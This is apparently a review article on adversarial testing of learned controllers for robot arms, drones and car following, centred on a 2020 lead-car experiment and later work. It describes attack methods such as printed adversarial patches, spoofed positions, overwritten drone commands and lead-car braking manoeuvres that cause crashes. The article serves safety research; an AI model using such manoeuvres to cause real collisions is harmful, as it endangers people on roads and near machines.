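# Adversarial testing of multi-agent control policies in robotic manipulation and unmanned aerial vehicles

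## Learned controllers and the adversaries used to test them

Adversarial testing is an automated search for situations where a controller fails. In robotics, the controller is often a neural network that learned its task from recorded examples or practice. It can pass every ordinary test and still have a serious weakness that might appear only when the network encounters another machine, a person, an oddly shaped object or a corrupted camera image.

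A robot arm that almost always succeeds at moving a block to a target can still fail when a second arm reaches across its path. It may stall or close its gripper on empty air. Even hundreds of earlier trials would not reveal this weakness if the arm worked alone in all of them. *Adversarial Skill Learning for Robust Manipulation* (Jian, Yang and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar simulated scene, with a second arm that had learned to obstruct the first.

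The arm's policy is the rule that turns its sensor readings into its next movement. It is a function, π, that takes an observation (such as a camera image and the current joint angles) and returns an action (how far to move each joint). The robot's computer evaluates π at every time step. A drone's policy takes position and velocity and returns commands such as pitch, roll and thrust.

Engineers have two main ways to produce a policy without writing it by hand. In reinforcement learning, they write a reward function that scores each step, and an algorithm adjusts the policy by trial and error to maximise r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes early rewards count for more than late ones. Imitation learning needs no reward function because the algorithm trains the policy to reproduce recorded demonstrations by a person or an older controller. *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight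 and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a policy that was trained entirely in simulation to avoid obstacles and then flew a real drone of over 7 kg, ten times the simulated weight. The paper also discusses earlier work that used imitation learning to copy a classical motion planner, which computes a path by explicit rules. With either method, the training data includes only situations that arose in the demonstrations or the simulator, so it won't include an arm reaching across the table unless somebody thought to add one.

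Reading a finished controller reveals little about how it will behave. A neural network's code is a short, generic series of multiplications and additions that looks the same for a good policy as for a bad one. The behaviour depends on the weights, the numbers that training adjusted, which contain no readable rules such as "if another arm approaches, wait". In *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020) trained a network to drive a lead car so that a learned following car would crash into it. That network is tiny, but its layer sizes still imply close to ten thousand weights. Policies that control an arm from camera images can have billions.

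### Why a second agent makes testing harder

The standard model of several decision-makers in one scene is the Markov game, or stochastic game. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, traces it to Shapley's work of 1953, and *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) takes its definition from a 1994 paper by Littman. A game with N agents has these parts:

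- a set of states S, where one state s describes the whole scene at one moment (for the two arms, every joint angle and the position of the block);
- a set of actions Aᵢ for each agent i;
- a transition function T(s′ | s, a₁, …, a_N), the probability that the scene moves from s to s′ when the agents take those actions together;
- a reward function rᵢ for each agent.

At each step, every agent observes part of the state and picks an action with its own policy. The transition function then gives the next state, and each agent receives its reward. If all the rewards are equal, the agents form a team. If there are two agents and r₂ = −r₁, the game is zero-sum, as in Jian and colleagues' setup with two arms. The general definition requires neither condition, so an adversary can have a separately designed reward.

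The trouble for a tester shows up when one writes the game from the first arm's side. Its effective transition function is

T₁(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) · T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂), summed over the second arm's actions a₂.

The second arm's policy, π₂, is part of the first arm's environment. If π₂ changes, the same movement by the first arm can have a different result, even though the table, the block and the laws of motion are unchanged. A measured success rate therefore applies to the policy only in combination with the particular agents it was tested with. A fixed list of test inputs doesn't solve this problem, because the first arm's movements affect what the second arm does next, which in turn affects what the first arm's sensors report. Testing every sequence of moves by the second arm is also infeasible, since even five possible moves at each of 50 time steps would give about 10³⁵ sequences.

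*Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of training drone-racing policies. Policies trained alone flew the fastest average laps in simulation, but when four copies of one raced together, they chose the same racing line and collided at the first gate with a probability of 85%. Policies trained together in a group of four avoided their training partners almost perfectly, but completed only about 60% of the race against copies of themselves. A tester who used only the training partners would have missed this failure.

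### Where an adversary can act

In this field, an adversary is anything an algorithm optimises to make the policy under test fail. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) classifies adversaries by whether they change the agent's observations, its actions or the dynamics of its environment. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) further divides changes to the dynamics by whether they come before, during or after the transition. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, instead uses layers of the robot's processing, such as perception, planning and action. Schott and colleagues' scheme is awkward for machines that share space, because it treats a neighbouring car's change of speed as an alteration of the transition function, in the same class as a change in the physics.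 A more useful scheme here gives other bodies their own class and sorts adversaries by four places where they can act.

An adversarial agent acts only as another body in the scene. It moves under the same physics as the machine under test and does not interfere with that machine's sensors or motors. The second arm in Jian and colleagues' work is an example. For drones, *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2025) describes a pursuer and an evader that learned by playing against each other, and reports 42 flights with two real 10 cm quadrotors. Both sides were learning, so this was not a test of a fixed policy, but a trained pursuer is the kind of opponent such a test would need.

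Other adversaries change the observations. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) tests a printed 18 cm square pattern mounted in view of a real arm's camera. Success fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials per condition. A drone may be vulnerable through its satellite navigation. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) considers false signals that shift the drone's estimated position away from nearby obstacles, so the policy receives clearances larger than the real ones.

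An adversary can also alter the commands after the policy issues them and before the motors carry them out. Jian and colleagues tested this on a robot claw that turns an object. The motors received a = â + αā, where â is the policy's command, ā is the disturbance, and α limits its size. At α = 0.5, where the disturbance could reach half the maximum command, random noise left the claw's success rate at 88%, while a learned disturbance of the same permitted size cut it to 2%. This gap is a strong argument for searching for failures rather than sampling at random. In *ASGARD*, Salehi and Pattabiraman (2026) consider a similar attack on drones, in which an intruder with write access to the drone's memory overwrites pitch, roll, thrust or speed gain. With just one of these corrupted, an ordinary reinforcement-learning controller completed 40% of its missions.

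Finally, some adversaries change the objects and surroundings. In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a search algorithm to deform objects such as plugs and bottles while keeping their shapes plausible. On a real arm, success fell from 90% on the original shape to as low as 22.5% on a deformed one. *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026) covers a drone competition in which programs place boxes inside a 70 by 40 metre area so that a simulated drone passes dangerously close to them. The system being tested, PX4-Avoidance, isn't described as a learned policy. The competition scores a set of test cases by how close the drone comes to the boxes and how much the cases differ from one another. Neither measure depends on the controller's internal workings, so the same method could test a learned controller.

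An attack can involve more than one of these places. In *Flying Adversarial Patches*, Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues (2023) proposed mounting a misleading image on one drone to steer another, and tested the idea on a publicly available neural network and dataset for autonomous drones. The drone carrying the image is physically present in the scene, but it does harm through the other drone's camera, and a drone without the image might have no effect on the same path. Kuutti and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by having their adversary drive a car without altering the follower's inputs. They gave this as their reason for treating each crash as evidence of a weakness in the learned policy.

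### What the tester may know, and what the test is for

Two adversaries that attack the same point in the system can differ in what they know. A white-box test uses the policy's internal workings. For a camera image, the usual white-box method computes the gradient, which shows how a small change in each pixel would affect the network's output, and changes all the pixels in the most damaging direction. The tester normally sets a perturbation budget ε and allows only altered images x′ that satisfy ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, where x is the original image. The budget matters as much as the algorithm, since almost any policy fails if the adversary can replace the whole image.

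A black-box test relies only on how the system behaves. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, describe an extreme case, a test of aircraft collision-avoidance software. The search supplies only seeds for the simulator's random-number generators, and gets back how likely the resulting events were and whether two aircraft came too close. The argument for black-box testing is mostly that it can handle large systems. Formal verification, a white-box method, can prove that no failure exists, but Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, judged networks with millions or billions of weights generally too large for it. An explainer by the Stanford AI Lab describes the choice as giving up formal guarantees for scale. A black-box search that finds no failures may not prove much,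 and *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* points out that failures are especially hard to find when the controller is well trained.

*One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used full access to FastWAM, a policy for a simulated robot arm, to design a printed pattern, then tested the pattern on other policies without any access to them. One version cut FastWAM's average success from 95.5% to about 35%, and that of a second policy, LaWAM, from 99% to about 42%. A random pattern lowered FastWAM's success to 62%, so much of its drop did not depend on the pattern's design. LaWAM still succeeded 92% of the time with the random pattern, so its result is better evidence that the design matters.

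Testing differs from adversarial training, although both need an adversary and often use the same algorithm to build it. In adversarial training, the policy learns too. Jian and colleagues define the objective as the policy's expected reward, minimized over the adversary's weights φ and maximized over the policy's weights θ, and their algorithm updates the two in turn. A test freezes θ and only minimizes over φ. The frozen policy becomes part of the adversary's environment, so the Markov game reduces to a problem with a single learner, and any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can serve as the test tool.

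Jian and colleagues also tested their adversaries on ordinary policies, but those adversaries had practised against the policies that trained alongside them, so the results probably understate what a dedicated adversary could do. Goel and colleagues instead ran a search against a frozen policy first, then trained the policy further on a shape that had defeated it, which brought its success rate with that shape on a real arm back up to as much as 90%.

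Safety testing and security analysis also differ in purpose. Safety testers want to know whether the machine can fail in circumstances that might plausibly arise, even if nobody is hostile. They use an adversary only to find such failures quickly, so they limit how it may move, or attach probabilities to disturbances and look for the most likely failure. Security analysts start from an attacker with a goal. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The natural probability of an event matters little there, because an attacker can cause something that would never happen by chance.

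A study's formulas may not show whether it models a fault or an attack. Jian and colleagues present a disturbance added to the claw's commands as motors in bad condition, while Salehi and Pattabiraman present a bias added to a drone's commands as an intrusion into memory. Although the formulas are nearly identical, worn motors need maintenance and a more tolerant policy, whereas an intrusion requires protected memory or, as in *ASGARD*, a separate monitor that repairs commands on their way to the motors.

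### The suggestion of 2020

Kuutti and colleagues tested a fixed driving policy as a black box. Their adversary was another body in the scene, limited to plausible speeds and accelerations. They looked for at-fault failures, meaning those the policy could and should have avoided under a stated rule. In one sentence of their concluding remarks, they proposed that the same general concept could be used for control policies in other multi-agent settings, "such as robotic manipulation or unmanned aerial vehicles", but they tested neither.

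An adversarial agent that moves plausibly, and has no access to the policy's weights, sensors or motors, has found at-fault failures in a learned driving policy. Whether such an agent can do the same for learned arms and drones is an open question. Driving was simpler in several ways. The lead car controlled only its acceleration, danger could be measured by the gap to the car behind, and everyday traffic rules offered a starting point for deciding who was to blame. Two arms over a table can touch at the elbow, the wrist or the block, and some of that contact may be part of the job. Drones meet in three dimensions and can disturb each other's air without touching.

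## Simulated tests of vehicle following

Two years before the lead-car experiment, Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for Benchmarking Collision Avoidance Mechanisms in Autonomous Vehicles*, proposed training one simulated car to crash into another and using the difficulty of that task to measure the target's safety. They tried this in TORCS, a car-racing simulator, on a driving policy learned by reinforcement learning and on Olethros, a driver program that plans ahead using a model of the car's motion.

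At each time step the adversary received a reward of 200η − d, where η was 1 during a collision and 0 otherwise, and d was the distance between the cars. The distance term allowed it to learn before its first collision. Over 100 runs, the adversary needed an average of 470 episodes, or simulated drives, to settle on a strategy against Olethros and 890 against the learned policy. After training, it took 22.4 seconds to hit Olethros and 51.3 seconds to hit the learned policy. Behzadan and Munir concluded that the learned policy was more resilient to direct collisions. Their measure of the adversary's highest total reward gave the opposite ranking, with 15,400 against the learned policy and 13,900 against Olethros. The maximum reward per step was 200, so totals that large require at least 70 steps of contact. The adversary probably earned most of its reward by staying in contact with the target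 after the first impact.

A bigger problem is that nothing limited how the adversary drove. Kuutti and colleagues pointed out that in the published examples it came up behind the target at high speed, which made a collision extremely hard to avoid. On a real road the adversary would be at fault, so the crash need not reveal any weakness in the target. They made a similar complaint about an early use of adaptive stress testing (a search for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure), because pedestrians were to blame for most of the collisions it found. Their own experiment puts the adversary in front of the target, which is then normally responsible for keeping its distance.

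### The lead-car experiment

The two cars drove along a straight simulated highway. Every 40 milliseconds the adversary received the follower's speed and acceleration, the relative speed of the two cars, and the time headway, which is the distance to the lead car divided by the follower's speed. Its only output was the lead car's acceleration for the next step.

Kuutti and colleagues limited the lead car's acceleration to between −6 and 2 m/s², so it could brake firmly but speed up only moderately. They tested four ranges of lead-car speed. One was 17 to 30 m/s (about 61 to 108 km/h), the range used to train both followers. The other three lowered the minimum to 12 m/s, raised the maximum to 35 m/s, or did both. For each episode, they drew a road friction coefficient at random from 0.4 to 1.0. Neither car could observe it, so the adversary had to find behaviour that worked on both dry and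 slippery roads.

Both followers aimed for a headway of 2 seconds. The imitation-learning policy was a simple network that received its own speed, the relative speed and the headway. The reinforcement-learning policy also received its own acceleration and had a memory layer that carried information from one step to the next. The experiment included only one network of each kind, so it can't separate the effect of the training method from that of the extra input and the memory.

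The adversary's reward at each step was min(1/t_h, 100), where t_h is the headway in seconds, calculated as the gap divided by the follower's speed. The reward was 0.5 at the intended headway of 2 seconds, 2 at half a second, and 100 at a hundredth of a second or less, which includes a collision. The same gap gave a larger reward when the follower was driving faster. For example, a 10 m gap gave 3 per step at 30 m/s but only 1.2 at 12 m/s.

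Under this reward, an adversary that maximized the undiscounted total might do better by never crashing, because a collision ended the episode. An uneventful five-minute episode has 7,500 steps, which at 0.5 each add up to 3,750. The discount factor γ, set to 0.99, fixes this by reducing the value of an endless series of 0.5s to 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50, which is less than the 100 given for the collision step alone. However, it also shortens the planning horizon, since a reward four seconds away counts for only about 37% of an immediate one.

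For each combination of follower and speed range, Kuutti and colleagues trained the adversary from scratch five times, with 2,500 episodes per run. Each episode ended after five minutes or at a collision. The runs totalled 100,000 episodes and roughly 8,000 simulated hours. The averages per run were as follows.

| Lead-car speed range | Collisions, imitation policy | Episodes to first collision, imitation policy | Collisions, reinforcement-learning policy | Episodes to first collision, reinforcement-learning policy |
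|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17–30 m/s | 486.6 | 563.2 | 0.0 | none found |
| 12–30 m/s | 799.6 | 245.3 | 0.0 | none found |
| 17–35 m/s | 315.2 | 1,030.8 | 1.2 | 2,451.0 |
| 12–35 m/s | 644.0 | 579.2 | 2.0 | 922.3 |

The original table prints 0.0 where this one has "none found". The collision counts for those settings are also zero, so 0.0 means that the adversary never caused a collision, not that there was an immediate crash. Over all the runs, the imitation policy had 11,227 collisions and the reinforcement-learning policy had 16, each in 50,000 episodes.

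Many of the 11,227 collisions reflect the same weaknesses, because the adversary tended to settle on one way of causing crashes within a run and repeat it. Separate runs settled on quite different ones. The counts cover the adversary's whole training, including the early episodes when it had learned almost nothing, so they understate how often a fully trained adversary would succeed.

Unexpectedly, the imitation policy averaged fewer collisions when the lead car's speed range was 17–35 m/s (315) than when it was 17–30 m/s (487), and its first collision came almost twice as late. Every manoeuvre available to the lead car in the narrower range was also available in the wider one, so a perfect adversary should have done at least as well there. The larger range seems to have made the adversary's learning problem harder. Collision counts therefore depend partly on the adversary's skill, although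 this difference is much smaller than the 700-fold gap between the two followers.

### How the imitation policy crashes

In one training run, the lead car repeatedly sped up and slowed down until the follower was accelerating hard toward it, then braked at full force. In another, it slowed until both cars were near the minimum speed, accelerated back to its maximum, waited for the follower to approach, and braked. Kuutti and colleagues traced both patterns to the same flaw in the imitation policy. When the headway was above 2 seconds, the policy kept accelerating to close the gap, even if the lead car was braking and the follower was already much faster.

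Headway is the gap divided by the follower's speed, so it is the same whether the follower is closing on the lead car or the lead car is pulling away. Suppose the follower is doing 28 m/s and is 60 m behind a lead car doing 17 m/s. The headway is 60/28 ≈ 2.14 seconds, which is slightly too long, so by headway alone the follower should speed up. But it is closing at 11 m/s, and at that rate it will hit the lead car in 60/11 ≈ 5.5 seconds.

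The policy received the relative speed it needed as an input, but its training examples may not have taught it to use that information here. The examples came from the simulator's built-in driver, which tries to keep a 2-second headway, and a driver that does this well is seldom far behind the vehicle ahead and closing fast.

Accelerating while the headway is above 2 seconds isn't enough to explain a crash, though. In the example, the headway falls to 2 seconds in less than half a second, but the gap is still 56 m. Even on the most slippery road in the experiment, where friction of 0.4 allows braking of about 3.9 m/s², the follower needs only 11²/(2 × 3.9) ≈ 15.5 m to lose its 11 m/s of excess speed. The imitation policy must therefore also have braked too late or too gently once the headway was below its target. Retraining it only to stop accelerating when it shouldn't might not correct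 its braking.

### Whether the follower could have avoided the crashes

Some simple mechanics can show whether a competent follower could have avoided the collisions. Let both cars travel at the same speed when the lead car begins to brake. The lead car slows by Δv at a rate b_L and then holds its new speed. The follower waits for a reaction time τ and then slows by the same amount at a lower rate, b_F. The gap shrinks by

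Δv · τ + (Δv²/2) · (1/b_F − 1/b_L).

In an unfavourable case from the original speed range, both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, 60 m apart. The lead car brakes at 6 m/s² to 17 m/s, and the follower waits one second before braking at 3.9 m/s². The gap shrinks by 13 m because of the delay and about 8 m because of the follower's weaker braking, leaving 39 m. This case favours the adversary, since a lead car on the same slippery road would have trouble braking at 6 m/s². In the widest range, where the lead car can slow from 35 to 12 m/s, the follower loses about 47 m of a 70 m gap. A follower that keeps a 2-second headway and reacts within a second can therefore avoid a collision in every range tested.

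This result depends on the minimum speed. If the lead car could brake from 30 m/s to a standstill, a follower keeping a 2-second headway would close on it by about 70 m and hit it. Kuutti and colleagues introduced the speed limits to keep the driving plausible, but the lower limit also guarantees that a reasonable follower can avoid a collision. A version of the test for arms or drones will need a limit that gives the same guarantee.

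*Learning to falsify automated driving vehicles with prior knowledge* (Favrin, Nenchev and Cenedese, 2021) tested an adaptive cruise controller, which holds a set speed or a set distance to the car ahead. The controller followed a written formula rather than a learned policy. The adversary chose each 30-second scenario in advance instead of reacting step by step. It set the follower's starting speed, the starting gap, and five periods of constant acceleration for the lead car. If the cars would collide even when both braked fully from the start, the adversary moved the scenario to the nearest one with a safe start.

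Their rule requires a starting gap of at least v_h²/(2b_h) − v_f²/(2b_f), where v is speed, b is braking deceleration, h is the follower and f is the lead car. They assumed that the follower could brake at only 3.5 m/s² and the lead car at about 7.9 m/s². With both cars at 30 m/s, the required gap is about 71 m, so a 2-second headway of 60 m would not count as a safe start.

Ruling out unavoidable crashes made the search more productive as well as fairer. With this restriction, the adversary found a scenario in which the follower began safely and crashed after about 16 seconds. Without it, the adversary made the lead car brake as hard as it could immediately, which is the scenario most engineers would have tried first.

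### The comparison with manual tests

Both followers in the 2020 experiment had earlier passed 10 hours of simulated driving without a collision. Engineers had defined the lead car's manoeuvres, including emergency ones, by hand and varied the details at random. The lead car had similar limits to the adversary's, except that it could reach 40 m/s. Kuutti and colleagues recorded 11,243 collisions in their adversarial tests and presented the difference as evidence that the adversary is much better at finding weaknesses.

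That comparison is unfair to the manual tests because the adversary had far more time. Each combination of follower and speed range received up to 1,040 hours of adversarial testing, compared with 10 hours for the manual tests. The adversary needed an average of 245 to 1,031 five-minute episodes, or about 20 to 86 hours, to cause its first collision with the imitation policy, depending on the speed range. Based on those averages, an adversary stopped after 10 hours would usually have found no collisions either.

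The real delay may be longer than those averages. The average of five whole numbers always ends in .0, .2, .4, .6 or .8, so it can't be 245.3 or 922.3. The most likely explanation is that the averages leave out runs in which the adversary never caused a collision.

The experiment had no baseline in which the lead car drove at random, within the same limits and for as many hours as the adversary. The adversary's early episodes are a poor substitute because it picks a new acceleration 25 times a second. Random choices made that often largely cancel out, so the car never brakes hard for long by chance. A fair random baseline would hold each acceleration for a second or more.

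The omission matters because random testing can work surprisingly well. In *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) repeated an earlier study of MORLOT, a test tool that used reinforcement learning to control a car in front, a pedestrian and the weather. It tested TransFuser, a learned driving system, in the open-source simulator CARLA. The earlier study had found MORLOT better than random testing. Giamattei and colleagues discovered that a setting in the published code changed how the program detected collisions. With the default setting, the random tests didn't use the simulator's collision sensors and missed many crashes.

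Giamattei and colleagues ran each method 20 times on each of three routes, with four hours per run. On the straight route, MORLOT found an average of 6.15 violations of the driving requirements and random testing found 6.20. With the sensors off, the average for random testing fell to 1.70. Results on the other two routes were similar, and there was no statistically significant difference between MORLOT and properly measured random testing. The researchers then designed a new adversary with a single objective and a neural network in place of MORLOT's lookup tables, which beat random testing in most scenarios. Only some adversary designs therefore outperform random testing, and the 2020 experiment did not measure whether its adversary did.

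The paper found that the imitation policy was far more fragile than the reinforcement-learning policy against adversaries with identical training budgets, although it had looked safer in the manual tests. In those tests, the imitation policy never came closer to the lead car than 23.8 m or 1.74 seconds, while the reinforcement-learning policy came within 7.8 m and 1.11 seconds. This reversal doesn't depend on the manual tests having equal time. An engineer relying on the manual results would have chosen the wrong policy, at least for traffic in which the car ahead behaves erratically.

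### Training both cars together

*ARC* (Adversarially Robust Control; Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden, 2021) used the adversary to repair the policy. It took the imitation policy from the earlier work and continued its training alongside the adversary, with the lead car's speed limited to 12–30 m/s, the range that had produced the most collisions.

ARC trains both networks on the adversary's loss, which measures how far the adversary is from earning a high reward. Training adjusts the adversary's weights to lower this loss and the follower's weights to raise it. The follower has no reward function of its own. The adversary also receives the follower's pedal command as input, which lets the training algorithm calculate how a small change in the follower's weights would affect the loss. This calculation requires access to the follower's weights, which the black-box test of 2020 did not.

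A follower trained only to counter the adversary may lose the ability to drive normally. ARC therefore adds a penalty proportional to |a_P − a_IL|, the difference between the new policy's pedal command and the one the original imitation policy would have given in the same situation. ARC also trains several adversaries in parallel, each in its own copy of the simulation, so that the follower doesn't learn to counter only one kind of attack.

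After training, the researchers froze each follower and trained five new adversaries against it, as in the 2020 test. The original policy averaged 800 collisions per run of 2,500 episodes. Followers trained with 5, 10 and 25 adversaries averaged 456, 224 and 78, the last a reduction of about 90%. With 50 adversaries, the average rose to 320. Every version had 2,500 training episodes in total, so each of the 50 adversaries trained for only about 50 episodes, which the researchers suspect was too few.

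Training with one adversary made the policy worse, with 1,150 collisions. When that adversary was also fixed and couldn't adapt, the follower crashed in 2,490 of the 2,500 episodes against new opponents and had 55 collisions in ordinary driving. It had learned little beyond how to handle that one opponent. A policy that passes a retest against the adversary it trained with may therefore be no safer, so the retest needs new adversaries.

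The version trained against a fixed adversary, without the penalty for departing from the original policy, was the only one with no collisions against new adversaries. But it was useless for vehicle following because in ordinary driving it stayed an average of 585 m behind the lead car, a headway of 21 seconds. The adversary's reward does not depend on how well the follower keeps up with the lead car, so collision counts have to be read together with a measure of normal performance.

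The best follower still crashed in about 3% of episodes, and the first collision took an average of 1,146 episodes, or about 95 hours. Its results in the ordinary driving tests were almost identical to those of the original policy, with no collisions and a minimum headway of 1.74 seconds. Those tests could detect neither the original flaw nor the improvement.

### A lead car that avoids the crash

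Zhu, Sidhu and Redmill (2024), in *Training Adversarial yet Safe Agent to Characterize Safety Performance*, criticised the 2020 experiment for judging safety by the number of episodes before the first collision. They argued that this number depends on luck and on the algorithm that trains the adversary, so it may not distinguish two fairly similar followers. The first collision found for one follower may also be a much more dangerous situation than the first for another. The late first collision in the 17–35 m/s range supports their criticism, since the follower was the same and only the adversary's options had grown.

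Their alternative reward for the lead car is highest when the gap to the car behind is 0.25 m, falls to zero at 20 m, and is lowest in a collision. The reasoning is that a safe follower lets other drivers take more risks without crashing. If two lead cars avoid accidents equally well, the one that brakes harder must have the safer car behind it.

To check whether the method ranks followers correctly, Zhu and colleagues tested it on two followers whose ranking they already knew. Both used the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for car following, with a minimum spacing of 10 m for one and 20 m for the more cautious one. They trained three lead cars against each follower. None of the six caused a crash in 200 test scenarios, and those trained against the more cautious follower braked harder, as predicted. When the lead car could also cut in from the next lane, crash rates were between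 0.5% and 3.5%, and the method again ranked the followers correctly.

The method gives a result even when neither follower can be made to crash, a case in which the 2020 test is no longer informative. But it has so far succeeded only on an easy case, in which one follower kept twice the spacing of the other and neither was a neural network with hidden flaws. A lead car that avoids collisions might also never expose a fault like the imitation policy's, which becomes obvious only when the follower fails to brake.

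Zhu and colleagues' rule for excluding unavoidable collisions is also weak. It removes only situations with less than 0.2 seconds to impact. A follower 5 m behind and closing at 11 m/s has 0.45 seconds to impact, so it stays in the data. At the model's maximum braking of 6 m/s², it would need a gap of about 10 m to avoid hitting a lead car that held its speed.

### Longer lines of cars

An attacker in a line of cars can cause a crash without being involved in it. *D4+* (Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues, 2025) puts an attacker at the head of four cars in the CARLA simulator and searches for manoeuvres that make the cars behind it collide with one another. It expresses this goal as a logical formula with two conditions: two of the followers come closer than a safe distance at some point, and the attacker always stays a safe distance ahead of the car behind it. A standard calculation converts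 the formula into a number that is positive when the attack succeeds and negative when it fails, so a search program can rank failed attempts by how close they came to succeeding.

The followers used programmed cruise control. The attacker chose a throttle or brake level every six seconds, and a smooth curve joined these values. The researchers compared two search methods, with 100 simulations for each setting. Bayesian optimisation builds a statistical model of which manoeuvres are promising and uses it to choose the next trial. The cross-entropy method repeatedly adjusts a probability distribution to produce more successful manoeuvres.

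When the cars were moving at a steady speed, Bayesian optimisation found 1,840 successful attacks and the cross-entropy method found 869. When the cars started from rest, the two methods found 1,594 and 369 respectively. Both methods used the same cars and the same number of simulations, so the difference came entirely from the search method. A manufacturer relying on the cross-entropy results would have judged the controller two to four times safer than one relying on Bayesian optimisation.

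The most common successful attacks resemble the ones from 2020. Starting from rest, the attacker braked fully, went to full throttle after about six seconds so that the others accelerated after it, and braked fully again at about 12 seconds. Two unrelated search methods, one applied to a learned policy and the other to a programmed controller, found the same manoeuvre, in which the attacker gets the follower to accelerate and then brakes, so it is a sensible one to include in any manual test of car following.

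It is less clear whether the followers in *D4+* were at fault. They tried to keep gaps of only 3 to 15 m at 20 to 30 m/s, or headways of 0.1 to 0.75 seconds. Most successful attacks occurred at gaps of 7 to 9 m. In earlier tests with simpler manoeuvres and gaps of 2 to 4 m, the attacker itself was usually hit. The fault lies mainly in setting the distance so short, and the researchers themselves advise keeping at least 11 m. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues were studying deliberate attacks, so they only needed to show that a malicious driver could cause the crash and drive away.

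When a car in the middle of a line brakes hard for the car in front, it can cause a collision with the car behind. The two-car test can't detect this failure because it rewards the follower for braking as hard as possible at any sign of danger. *Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases* (2025) describes a reinforcement-learning controller that takes both neighbouring cars into account. In simulated high-risk cases, the controller raised the share without a collision from 36.77% to 99%.

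The third car also changes which collisions are avoidable. *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the braking distances of the front and rear cars and notes that some scenarios end in a collision whatever the middle car does. If the rear car needs much more distance to stop than the front car, the gap between them can become shorter than the middle car.

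### Rewarding only the crashes that count

The 2020 experiment used fixed speed and acceleration limits to keep its collisions avoidable. That works for two cars in one lane, where a single formula covers every case. Fixed limits are not enough once cars can change lanes or meet at junctions, and several recent tests check separately whether each collision was avoidable.

*Dynasto* (2026) uses a highway adversary that can change lanes as well as speed. A collision counts as a success for the adversary only if it meets formal rules for a valid failure. A second stage replays the adversary's recorded movements from different starting positions to look for further failures. This takes less computation than training a new adversary for every starting position, but the replayed adversary no longer reacts to the car under test.

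*Teach-to-Crash* (2026) uses language models to write test scenarios and a distance rule to judge whether the resulting collisions were avoidable. A collision counts as avoidable if, at any sampled moment shortly beforehand, the car had at least 5 m of free space to the side or more than v²/(2 × 6.5) + 1.5 m ahead of it, which is about 32 m at 20 m/s. By this rule, 39.8% of collisions were avoidable when CARLA's built-in autopilot was driving, compared with 84.1% when a learned system was driving. The rule allows no reaction time and requires only one moment with enough room, so it probably labels some collisions avoidable that no driver could have prevented. *Teach-to-Crash* calls the rule a proxy and the test of the learned system exploratory.

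*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares the car under test with a model driver. A United Nations regulation on automated driving, R157, refers to a "careful and competent" human driver, and researchers have written formulas for when such a driver would notice a danger and how hard they would brake. The car under test is responsible for a collision if the model driver would have avoided it in the same situation. The adversary is trained to cause collisions for which the car is responsible.

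With city traffic data, the car under test was responsible for 88.7% of the collisions according to the main model driver. The share was 79.7% and 97.1% with two other model drivers, so the choice of model can change the result by 17 percentage points. The car was responsible according to all three models in 73.8% of the collisions, and only 2.2% were unavoidable for all three. For the best competing method, the share according to the main model driver was only about half of 88.7%, so that driver would also have crashed in most of the collisions the method found.

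Xiao and colleagues used the same adversary, without retraining, on other roads. The share fell to 76.4% on Chinese highways and 57.5% at German roundabouts. They attribute the low figure at roundabouts to curved paths and sideways approaches, because the model drivers respond mainly by braking. Braking is nearly always the right response to a car ahead in the same lane, but it may stop the driver in the path of a car coming from the side.

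## Theory: what a discovered failure proves, and what a clean result does not

The reinforcement-learning follower in the 2020 experiment had no collisions in two of the four speed ranges. It may have been safe in those ranges, or the adversary may have missed a manoeuvre that would have caused a crash. Choosing between these explanations requires stating exactly what problem the adversary was trying to solve.

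### From two players to one

Once a tester freezes the policy under test, the adversary faces a Markov decision process, which is a Markov game with only one player. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, derive this process by making the frozen policy, π_v, part of the adversary's transition function, T_α, just as the second arm's policy was part of the first arm's transition function. Because π_v is frozen, the same move in the same state always gives the same probabilities for the next state, as ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithms assume. A tester who wrote the simulator knows the game's transition function but not the black-box policy π_v, so the adversary still has to learn by trial and error.

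*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that the most an attacker can gain against a given policy is the optimal value of a decision process of this kind. The reduction also works for adversaries that perturb the policy's inputs, as in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). It works for scenes with several frozen policies too, and *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving* (2021) applies it to two learned driving policies and one adversarial car.

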